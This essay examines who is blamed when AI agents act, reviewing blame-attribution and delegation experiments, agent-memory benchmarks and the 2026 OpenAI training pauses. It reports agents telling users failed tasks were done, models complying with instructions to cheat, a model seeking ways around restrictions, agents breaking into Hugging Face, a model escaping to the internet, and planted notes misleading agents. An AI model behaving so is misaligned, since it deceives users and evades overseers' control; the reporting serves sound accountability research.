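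According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, when a customer held Air Canada to its chatbot's promise of a cheaper fare, the airline claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for what it had told him. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it.

The excuse failed before the tribunal, and in Shambaugh's case it was a partial admission of fault, since a critic would accuse the agent's owner of exactly that lack of oversight. Anonymity protected the owner, and that had nothing to do with the agent's memory. But the tribunal decided only who was liable, so it did not have to consider whether ordinary people see a chatbot as the cause of a loss or think it deserves blame, and people can answer those two questions differently.

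### Whom onlookers blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with a total of 689 people in the UK and the US. Each participant read a short story in which money disappeared from hacked bank accounts. They then rated how far each party had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome, and estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party. Each party had a separate scale from 0 to 100, so participants could fully blame both the AI and the human.

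In the opening study, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money. The user didn't say how, and the AI hacked banks. Participants rated the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the loss, and the AI 78 and the user 45 for blame.

The next two studies changed who decided what, and then swapped the human and the AI. These are the average ratings, rounded:

| Story | Person, cause | Person, blame | AI, cause | AI, blame |
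|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders an AI to hack banks | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| A person asks an AI for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| An AI decides by itself to seek money and chooses hacking | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |
| An AI orders a person to hack banks | 84 | 87 | 56 | 57 |
| An AI asks a person for money, and the person chooses hacking | 93 | 94 | 27 | 26 |

People blamed the AI far more when it had chosen the method. In the top row, they still saw it as a substantial cause but blamed it much less, so they distinguished causing harm from deserving blame. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made no significant difference to how far participants thought it had caused the loss, even though the AI in that story was seeking power. This is a problem for withholding goals as a way to keep blame on people, because in these stories the freedom to choose a method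 had already shifted blame onto the AI.

The user's blame fell from 87 to 50, but this is weak evidence that the AI shielded the user, because one user ordered a theft and the other asked for money. A human boss who told an employee to bring in more money would also get less blame for a robbery than a boss who ordered one. Bryson's moral hazard argument depends on whether an AI shields its user from blame any better than an employee would. Carro and Lagnado's results can't show this because they did not include a story in which a person gives the instruction to another person.

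The stories with the roles swapped suggest that people blame a machine less readily than a human. A person who hacked banks on an AI's orders got a blame score of 87 out of 100, while an AI that did so on a person's orders got 47. When the hacker had also made the decision, the person got 94 and the AI 74. Still, 74 is a lot of blame for an AI, which Bryson puts in the same class as dishwashers.

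These are early results from a preprint, and some of its sample counts are inconsistent. The study behind the first three rows recruited 159 people, but its reported groups total 162. Participants also judged a fictional and rather lurid crime, and saying whom you would blame in a story is easier than deciding whom to sue or dismiss.

Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that earlier research is mixed. In studies of self-driving vehicles, people blamed the systems more than the humans. In healthcare stories they judged the two about equally, and in a farming story Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation that had made the same decision. Joo (2024) found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable. This result is the most relevant to the invoice agent that signs its emails "Sam", because it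 suggests that a human-like manner could lead people to blame the firm's staff less than they deserve. It supports withholding that manner, which a designer can do without changing the agent's memory.

### Developers and component parts

Companies that make AI systems would gain most if the public blamed the machine, but Carro and Lagnado's evidence on this is fairly reassuring. In their fourth study, 160 people read versions of the story that included the developer. In one version, a user ordered the AI to hack banks. The developer had found in testing that the AI could do this but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the user only asked for money and left the AI unsupervised, and the developer had never run the tests.

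Participants judged the developer a major cause of the loss in both stories, and did not rate it significantly below the user who ordered the theft or the AI that chose it. In the first story, they thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm, although it was among the parties furthest removed from the theft. Their ratings of the developer for causation and blame did not differ significantly between the two stories, so they judged ignoring a warning about as harshly as never looking for one. That is close to Bryson's view that people who blind themselves to what a machine will do are still responsible for it.

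Including the developer barely changed the ratings of the AI compared with the earlier study without one, but it lowered the ratings of the user, significantly so when the AI had chosen the method. Participants seem to have moved some responsibility from the user to the developer. Carro and Lagnado consider this notable in light of the responsibility gap, since people still held developers responsible even when they thought the AI had played the leading part.

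A regulator should not rely too heavily on this result, because both developers had done something plainly wrong and the story told participants so. Outside an experiment, the public usually learns about skipped tests only if somebody discloses them. No version of the story had a developer who took all reasonable care, which is the case that worried Matthias. He also asked whether people deserve the blame, and a survey can only show whether others are willing to assign it.

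The last study in the series is more worrying. Another 160 people read about the same AI, now described as two components: a language model that interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's average blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI system. The language model was rated 70 and the tool 79. When the user had ordered the theft, the split made almost no difference, and the user was rated 93.

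The user who asked for money did the same thing in both descriptions, so this is the best evidence in the series that a description of the machinery can reduce the blame a person receives. Part of the gap may come from differences between the participants, because Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately and their average ages were about 38 and 45.

A 2026 conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* calls a similar problem the "responsibility cascade". SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes it as the gradual loss of moral responsibility across the steps of an agentic workflow, in which one model might draft a plan, another retrieve data and a tool act on the result. The firm's invoice agent could easily become such a workflow, with one model reading the email about the new bank account, another updating the supplier's record, and a payment program sending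 the money, each relying on the step before.

The cascade is a framework, not an experimental finding, and the two-component study only partly supports it. Participants did take blame off the user, but much of it moved to the components instead of disappearing. That does little to help a supplier who wants someone to answer for a missing payment, because nobody can make a language model or a payment program answer for it.

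### Whether people behave worse when they delegate

Bryson also worries that people who expect a machine to take the blame may take less care or do things they would otherwise be ashamed of. The best evidence on this is about dishonesty. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes 13 experiments, most of which use a die-rolling game. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns that many US cents, so anyone can cheat by reporting a higher number.

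In their first study, 597 people did this for ten rolls under one of four arrangements. Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. The others had a machine report for them and differed in how they instructed it:

- **Rules.** The participant told the machine which number to report for each possible roll. About 75% were honest.
- **Examples.** The participant picked one of three sets of sample reports for the machine to learn from, ranging from accurate to always reporting a six. About 50% were honest.
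- **Goals.** The participant set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% were honest.

A second study with 801 people let participants in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction was on offer, and the results for those who delegated were much the same. The pattern also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

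Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by deniability. Someone who writes a rule that turns a two into a six has to admit to themselves that they are cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. This is plausible, but the experiments did not measure whether participants blamed the machine. The researchers asked about moral emotions and found no clear pattern. They also had not expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% among people who wrote explicit rules, since those people had no such deniability. Perhaps delegating also makes cheating easier in some other way.

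These numbers seem to support withholding agency, since the dial gives people an agent that pursues goals. But most people direct AI agents in ordinary language, and in a third study 390 participants wrote instructions that way for both a human and a machine. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate for explicit rules. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

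A fourth study used a tax game, in which people reported their earnings and the tax went to the Red Cross. Participants did ask machines to cheat slightly more, telling them to declare 83% of income on average, compared with 85% for human agents. If people thought AI would shield them from blame much better than a human assistant would, the difference should have been larger in both studies.

The bigger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Human agents, of whom 975 took part in the die game, carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying. The AI models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. An employer who replaces a person with software therefore loses many of these refusals, and removing the software's memory does not restore them.

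The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now well behind the best available, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Telling the models not to cheat worked best when the researchers added an explicit ban on that particular behaviour to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well, and the newer models responded less than GPT-4 to all the warnings.

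None of the machines in the die game needed an identity or a memory of earlier sessions. The finance manager could give Version A, the stateless invoice agent, an instruction such as "get the overdue total down before the auditors come" and leave the method as vague as participants did when they set a dial. To act on this evidence, the firm would make her specify which payments the agent may delay and what it may tell suppliers. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. They also recommend always giving people the option not to delegate. In the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer not to delegate in future.

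### The worker nearest the machine

People can also blame someone who had little power to prevent the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the worker nearest an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. This is close to the reverse of what Bryson fears, because people do blame a human, but the wrong one.

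*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) provides some evidence of what this looks like at work. The researchers interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, and the management group included two crew members at a chain. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system.

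The doctors kept the final decision ("We make the final call," one radiologist said) and wanted the software to help them check their own judgment. The bankers and loan officers were in a worse position, because an automated system approved or refused the loan and they had to tell the customer. One of them said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only say that he was sorry.

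Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". They call the wider pattern, in which workers must still answer for outcomes that a machine now decides, "accountability-authority asymmetry". Two of the bankers had seen refusals that seemed to ignore a customer's circumstances, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. The system gave them little ability to record the exception or change the result.

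The interviews with managers show a subtler way to shift blame. A recruiting director said that staff usually went along with the AI's recommendation, and that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." If following the machine needs no explanation and departing from it does, a cautious employee will follow it even when she has doubts. The prospect of fewer questions from her colleagues is enough to motivate her, even if she doesn't think the software is a moral agent.

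This is a small study, and each way of using AI came almost entirely from one line of work, so the difference between the doctors and the bankers may partly reflect differences between medicine and banking. Lee and colleagues spoke only to the workers. Having to explain a refusal to an angry customer is also different from being blamed for it, and the study did not measure how much blame the customers assigned or whether anyone was disciplined. However, SmarterArticles reports a similar finding from a multi-year field study by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which found that employers expect workers to justify and defend AI decisions they did not make.

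The interviews and the bank-hacking stories can be reconciled. Carro and Lagnado's participants knew what the user, the AI and the developer had each done, whereas a customer refused a loan sees only the person across the desk. People may be willing in principle to blame a developer and still complain to whoever they can see. In the invoice case, that would be the clerk whose login appears on the payment.

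Legal responsibility can differ from the blame people assign. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) analysed the terms of service for AI agents and found that they treat whatever the agent does as an extension of what the user intended. Users own the output and are responsible for it, however much the agent did by itself. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a user less when the AI had chosen its own method, but these contracts still hold that user responsible. Such a contract can settle costs between a company and its customer, but it has no bearing on who deserves the blame and doesn't bind a stranger whom the agent has harmed.

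### Perceived autonomy and the missing test of memory

If people blame machines that seem autonomous, designers might reduce that blame by making machines seem less autonomous. In her slides, Bryson reports that transparency made the humanoid robot in her pilot seem less autonomous, but the published summary differs. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, including Bryson, 2024) had participants interact with a Pepper robot and tested whether displaying its goals and behaviour changed how they saw it. The preliminary finding was that users may attribute more agency to a robot that displays its goals.

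Both could be true. A robot that visibly has a goal may look more like an agent and also remind people that somebody wrote the goal. But that is a guess, and a pilot can't settle it, because pilots are meant to try out a procedure and their estimates are usually too uncertain to build on. The participants in this pilot also weren't judging a harm, so it offers no direct evidence on blame.

Other work also suggests that autonomy has no single fixed effect on people's sense of control. *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* compared robots whose independent choices helped the participant with robots whose independent choices did not change the outcome. People felt more in control when the choices did not change the outcome in two experiments, and when the choices helped them in two others. A clerk may also feel in control of an agent that she could not actually stop.

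None of the experiments described here tested whether people assign blame differently when an AI system remembers earlier episodes or keeps the same identity over time, so they don't test the claim that removing persistence keeps blame on people. Carro and Lagnado came close to testing this when they split the AI into parts. They noted that real agents usually combine a language model, a memory and external tools, but they left the memory out of the story for simplicity.

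Memory might shift blame either way. A notes file could make Version B look like somebody who should have known better, which would take blame off the staff if Joo's finding about perceived minds applies. It could also shift blame towards the firm, because somebody could have read the notes in the months they were there. A fair test would show people three versions of the same fraudulent payment, one with the notes, one without them, and one in which a human bookkeeper kept them. People would then say separately what caused the loss, who deserves blame and who should repay it.

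One supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues is more relevant to an agent's history, though it measured choices and not blame. Participants could pick a human or a machine agent after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Someone who picks an agent based on its record can hardly claim to be surprised by what it does, so the firm's auditors have a reason to want that record whether or not the agent can read it.

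## Why do companies build agents that persist, and could they stop?

If a firm ran only stateless agents, staff would have to repeat instructions, and an agent would start from nothing whenever a job outlasted a session. Companies build persistent agents largely to avoid these problems. Several research groups have tested how much memory helps by running the same agent with and without it. Their results range from very large gains in performance to serious losses, depending on what the agent keeps and whether anything has changed since it made its notes.

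### The same agent with and without memory

*AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for agents that operate spacecraft, reports the largest loss from forgetting. An agent called Pi scored an average of 62 points lower in a new session after a restart than it did within a single session. Adding Mem0, a program that stores and retrieves memories, cut the loss to 12 points, and searching stored text for relevant passages cut it to 29. The two methods scored about the same within a single session, so a firm that tested them only there would have missed the difference.

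Other researchers use ALFWorld, a simulated house in which agents do chores such as heating, cleaning and moving objects. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), the model Qwen3.5-27B completed 61% of the tasks without memory and 96% with the researchers' own memory system. Much of the gain came from choosing what to remember. When the researchers switched off the two tests used to select which memories to store, success fell to 73%.

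An agent can do worse with unselected memories than with none. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), a smaller model completed 72% of 134 ALFWorld tasks without memory, but only 20% when given full records of past runs. A larger model fell from 87% to 69%. The researchers' own method, which adapts an old record to the new task, raised the two models to 81% and 93%, though only the larger model's gain was statistically significant. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 45 to 36, when researchers gave the much older GPT-3.5-turbo raw records of its successes.

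In several of these studies, researchers tested a memory system they had built themselves, which is a reason for some caution about the best figures. A bigger problem is that the studies compared agents that had a memory with agents that had nothing in its place. A firm that withheld memory could still have people write down useful lessons and put them in the agent's fixed instructions. None of the studies tested that arrangement, so the figures probably overstate what the firm would lose.

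### When experience goes out of date

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to an experienced agent when its tools change without notice. The researchers, at the University of Chicago, eBay and the University of Florida, built small calendar, task list and mail programs, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the highest priority was 1 in one version of the task list and 4 in the other. Some agents did one task and then a similar one, sometimes after the program had been switched to its other version without notice. Other agents did only the second task.

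When the documentation gave the range of the numbers but not their meaning, agents without experience had to guess and succeeded in 63% of tasks. Agents whose experience was still valid always succeeded. Agents whose experience came from before the change succeeded in only 23%, so they would have done better with no memory.

Incomplete documentation caused only some of the failures. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in at least 88% of tasks, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26% to 49%. At most 6% of the experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, and they repeated an old field name even when the tool's current definition, which they could see, listed a new one.

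Suppose the firm's payment program marks urgent invoices with a 1, and an update reverses the scale. Version B has been typing 1 for months and would probably keep doing so, sending the most urgent payments to the back of the queue. The firm might not find out from the agent. Xu and colleagues found that agents given complete documentation told the user the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs.

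Telling the agents about the update barely helped, raising success from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back the stored result before reporting raised it to 91%, or to 69% when the documentation was incomplete, but more than doubled the number of model calls. A firm can therefore recover much of the safety it loses by giving agents memory, but it has to pay for the extra calls on every task, including those where nothing has changed.

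The tasks were short and used invented services, with a single silent change each, and none of the six models was a leading one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Real updates often cause error messages, which would give an agent a reason to check.

Xu and colleagues also set tasks that depended on something the user had said before. For example, the user called two people "my review panel" and later asked for a meeting with the panel. Agents with no access to the earlier exchange succeeded in 3% to 10% of such tasks. A new secretary would fail too, and the user could solve the problem by naming the two people again. One benefit of memory, then, is that it saves people time. This matters for responsibility because people would have spent some of that time restating what they wanted, and perhaps noticed that it had changed.

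The results are also mixed in longer work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on AI research projects, reports that retained experience helps when it preserves something a new agent would struggle to rediscover in the time left. It hurts when it locks in an early misjudgement or keeps the agent on a decent approach that a fresh start would improve on.

### Passing work from one session to the next

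Some jobs don't fit into a single context window, even if the company cares little about long-term memory. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* is about tasks that take hours or days. A harness is the software around a model that runs it, connects its tools and decides what text it receives. Anthropic's engineers drew on the working habits of human engineers to design theirs.

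A conference talk on AI Engineer's site (2026) explains the resulting method using a request to build a copy of the messaging program Slack. An "initializer" turns the vague request into a list of features marked by whether each passes its tests, a progress file, a setup script, and a Git repository, which keeps every saved version of the code. In a later session, an agent can read these files, see which features still fail, and carry on.

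An agent that works this way is persistent, but its notes are ordinary files, and with Git an investigator can see what they contained on any earlier day. That would have helped with Version B's false note. The firm could also have a clerk read and correct the progress file before each new session. Since a person would then approve whatever carried over, the design would be stateless for practical purposes. But work would stop whenever the clerk was off duty, and companies want long-running agents partly because they can work through the night.

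Developers keep changing these arrangements. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window. The company's engineers dealt with this by having the harness reset the context, and they warn that such fixes can become outdated as models improve. A law that named particular kinds of notes file would become outdated too.

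METR, the research organisation that studied the July incident at OpenAI, estimates models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of about three and a half hours, although a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

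Notes between sessions become more useful as tasks get longer, because a larger job produces more text than one context window can hold. But longer tasks alone don't require an agent to remember anything once the job is over. A firm could let an agent take notes during a two-day task and delete them afterwards, though it would lose any that could help with later tasks.

### What is on sale, and who uses it

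In the autumn of 2026, the largest AI companies began selling agents designed to persist. Anthropic's November guide, *Building always-on agents* (2026), describes agents that run indefinitely and decide "how and when to act across many sessions".

OpenAI launched its version, called Dots, on 29 September. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reported. Anthropic opened a limited preview of Claude Duet in October, and the search company Perplexity followed with Teammates, according to The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Launches 'Teammates', Always-On AI Agents For Work*. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* gives the details of Duet's memory and permissions. The three products differ in what they carry over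 and when they involve the user:

| Agent | What it carries over | When it involves the user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Dots | Context across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams | Asks for approval before sensitive actions |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | Memory, skills and app connections from the user's Claude account | Asks before it sends messages, pays, signs or deletes |
| Perplexity's Teammates | Projects, skills and memory from Perplexity's earlier agent system | Follows rules that the user sets |

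Meta's Muse seems to have the largest audience. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* cites the data provider Sensor Tower, which counted more than 10 million downloads of the Muse app in a little over a month. ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million in the same period after its release, though many people were already using ChatGPT on the web by then. Muse seems to be keeping users at about the same rate as ChatGPT did. Instinct, a smaller rival that people reach by text message, says around half of those who sign up still use it weekly after the first month.

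These people chose a whole product, so we can't tell from their numbers how much they value its memory. The same article quotes an investor who thinks the main difference from older assistants is that the new ones act without waiting for a request. An assistant could do that by checking the user's calendar on a timer, and Duet partly works this way, checking connected accounts every few hours. But an assistant without memory would offer the same restaurant every week, however often the user refused.

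Demand for AI agents is growing, mostly among large firms. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion a year, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Such answers depend on the question. In an earlier PwC survey of 300 senior executives, cited in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, 79% said their companies were adopting agents, but only 17% said agents were fully adopted across almost all workflows.

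The McKinsey survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Version A, which is stateless, meets that definition. So the rise from 27% to 40% is evidence of demand for agents, but we don't know how many of them keep a memory.

Profits have not grown in step. Only 37% of respondents said AI had made any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. This figure covers all AI, including chatbots, and relies on what respondents believed about their accounts. The gains may take longer to arrive, they may go to workers and customers, or they may be small. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, so the flat figure doesn't show that the tools are useless. It does count against the idea that large firms would be giving up large, obvious profits by going without persistent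 agents, at least so far.

### Three ways to be untenable

People who call withholding persistence "untenable" may mean that no firm could afford to do it alone, that no government could enforce it, or that it would be a mistake even if everyone complied.

A haulage company that limited its drivers' hours by itself might lose contracts to companies that didn't. A legal limit, with a device in each cab that records driving time, removes much of that disadvantage. Whether rivals ignore the limit has no bearing on whether it is set at the right number of hours.

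**Too costly for one firm.** Suppose a persistent agent would earn a firm 2 million a year more than a stateless one. Each year there is a 2% chance that its persistence leads to a harm of 150 million, perhaps because a planted note spreads through the accounts of many customers. On average the harm costs 3 million a year, so the agent does more damage than good. The firm, however, compares its earnings with the part of the harm that it will have to pay for:

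- If it pays a third, its average cost is 2% of 50 million, which is 1 million a year. It comes out 1 million ahead, and it builds the agent.
- If it pays everything, its average cost is 3 million a year. It loses 1 million, and it doesn't build the agent.

The firm breaks even when it pays for two-thirds of the harm. The share it pays depends on the law, insurance, how many victims sue, and what the firm owns. A firm with only 50 million in assets can't pay for more than a third of this harm, whatever a court orders.

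The choice need not be between memory and no memory. Suppose the firm can spend 800,000 a year on people who check the agent's notes and confirm unusual actions, and that this lowers the yearly chance of the harm from 2% to 0.5%. These are the firm's average yearly results, in millions:

| | Firm pays a third of the harm | Firm pays all of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless agent | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent agent, no checks | +1.00 | −1.00 |
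| Persistent agent with checks | +0.95 | +0.45 |

A firm that pays a third of the cost does slightly better without the checks, so it skips them, but a firm that pays the whole cost builds the agent and also pays for the checks. Making firms bear the whole cost therefore doesn't necessarily drive persistent agents off the market. In this example, it leads to a persistent agent that somebody monitors, and the public is better off than with no agent.

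Competition can change this result. Suppose checks aren't available, and a rival in a country with weaker rules builds its own persistent agent and undercuts the firm. The firm now loses 1.5 million a year in business if it goes without an agent, but only 1 million on average if it builds one and keeps its customers, so building is cheaper even though the firm pays for all of the harm. This is the strongest version of the claim that a firm can't hold back alone, and a rule that also covered the rival would remove that pressure.

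These conclusions depend on uncertain inputs. Nobody knows the yearly chance that an agent's memory will cause a 150 million harm, and the McKinsey figures suggest that many firms couldn't show the 2 million gain from persistence either. If persistence earned the firm only 500,000 a year, the firm would lose money on the agent even if it paid for only a third of the harm. Giving up persistence may cost some firms less than they think.

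The objection that a ban would be impossible to enforce is stronger against a ban on memory in general than against limits on particular products. A government could forbid OpenAI to sell Dots and would soon know if the company disobeyed. It would be much harder to stop a firm from keeping a text file and sending its contents to a stateless model with each request. The model's developer receives the file but can't easily tell whether a clerk or the agent wrote it. If the firm runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer receives nothing.

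Besides governments and developers, businesses such as banks, shops and email services can limit agents, because an agent needs them to accept what it does. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*, a large online retailer blocked Muse from its shopping site shortly after the launch, citing privacy and security. The retailer may have had commercial motives too, and a determined user might get around the block. But a company that controls access can refuse an agent without knowing anything about its memory, so rules about what agents may do are easier to enforce than rules about what they may remember.

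The proposal would be wrong if removing memory didn't keep people responsible, or if it sacrificed too much when a less burdensome measure would work as well. Being burdensome or hard to enforce wouldn't by itself make it wrong. The experiments on memory help show how much would be lost. A firm whose suppliers, rules and software change often may lose little, since old experience misleads agents there. The loss is greater for an assistant that has to know its user, and for projects that run over many days.

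### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI held back its most capable systems several times in 2026, which gives some evidence about whether companies can stop when they want to.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, retrained the model, and added a monitor that examines each session as a whole and can halt it, before restoring limited access.

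OpenAI used "persistence" here to mean that the model kept trying within one long session. It did not blame memory carried over from earlier tasks. Its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so part of its remedy was to train them to remember, which produced a model that stayed within bounds for longer. This agrees with Chen's finding that agents break rules that have dropped out of their record.

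The next pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards for what it does) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It cited the break-in and early signs that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that one large run restarted on 28 August.

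OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Outside experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The article also noted that work on customer products continued. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it would at first give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

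In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that the pause lasted 11 days. Before training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, teams of agents tried to break out of the restricted environments, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

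Also in late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. That makes this the closest case to a company giving up a more independent agent. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Those weaknesses would make it harder for anyone to answer for the agent's work, though OpenAI did not put it in those terms.

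The restraint lasted less than two months. After scrapping the earlier version, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. OpenAI presented the new model as its most capable for complex professional projects and said that its documents follow the user's directions more closely, which is different from staying within its permissions. Bloomberg described the release in the context of OpenAI's competition with Anthropic for business customers, and it came days before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading.

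OpenAI launched Dots, an always-on agent, on 29 September, the same week it paused training of its most capable models and while that pause was still in force. This makes sense if OpenAI was worried about models escaping their test environments, and it suggests that OpenAI didn't see lasting memory as the danger. OpenAI has also said it will slow or stop developing or deploying systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard. That promise would cover a persistent agent only if OpenAI decided that it couldn't make the agent safe.

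So competition doesn't make restraint impossible, since a leading company can hold back a product for weeks, at real expense and with a strong rival close behind. But OpenAI acted for reasons of safety and security, after failures that had embarrassed it and might have exposed it to legal claims, and it resumed work once it had new safeguards. It held back when much of the harm threatened to fall on OpenAI itself. Its pauses don't show whether it would permanently give up a profitable feature to keep strangers from losing track of who is responsible.

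Anthropic's limits on Claude Duet may be a better guide to what firms will give up for a longer time. Duet can't trade stocks or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. It can search a small firm's books for unpaid invoices and use a virtual card for some purchases that the user has approved. It apparently couldn't make the bank transfer that sent Version B's payment to the fraudster. Anthropic let Duet keep its memory but withheld a power that would have made a false memory expensive.

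## How can people stay responsible for agents that persist?

Claude Duet remembers its user but can't move money between accounts. Someone who shares Bryson's aim but doubts that companies will stop building AI with memory might accept a similar compromise, in which society lets AI systems accumulate notes, goals and logins but refuses to treat any of the systems as a responsible party. This is consistent with Bryson's writing, since she objects to machines taking the blame and wants their memories backed up.

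Refusing an agent the status is easier than making sure a person is responsible for what it does. The passengers at the unstaffed railway station had no machine to blame, but they also had nobody to complain to. If an agent can never be responsible for a payment, a person has to be, and it should be someone who could have known roughly what the agent would do and could have changed it.

### What each person could know and change

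Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by a US law firm, describes the chain of people behind an agent. A developer trains the model, a vendor turns it into a product, a business gives it logins and a task, and an employee sets it to work, sometimes without telling the IT or legal department. One of the managers whom ITPro interviewed would add a named owner for every important workflow, with the authority to change or suspend it. In Version B of the invoice agent, the chain would look like this:

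| | Could have known | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the model believes a false claim in an email | The model's training, and the warnings that come with it |
| Vendor | Whether the agent records where each note came from | The design of the notes file, the default limits and the logs |
| Firm (deployer) | Who its suppliers are, and how much the agent could spend | Whether to run the agent, with what login and under whose supervision |
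| Named owner | What the agent had written and paid, given time to look | The agent's permissions, its notes and whether it keeps running |
| Clerk (user) | The one case in front of her | Usually nothing beyond that case |

Nobody in the table knew enough to prevent the fraud. The developer could not have foreseen the note about this supplier but could have foreseen notes of that kind, because planted text is a well-known danger. The firm knew that a change of bank should be checked by phone but may not have known that the agent would mark an unverified email as confirmed. So part of each party's responsibility is to tell the others what it knows.

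When a firm starts using a persistent agent, the developer and the vendor know far more than the firm about how the agent behaves. By month four, its behaviour depends partly on notes that only the firm could have read. Responsibility for what the agent does should therefore move towards the firm as the notes accumulate, unless the vendor keeps them on its own servers and gives customers no way to inspect them.

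Two executives whom ITPro interviewed would put most of the responsibility on the deployer. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, said, "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." The rule is sensible within a firm because it protects the clerk closest to the mistake. Between firms, it also suits vendors like Basware, since the customer owns the process.

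### The excuse that the machine did it

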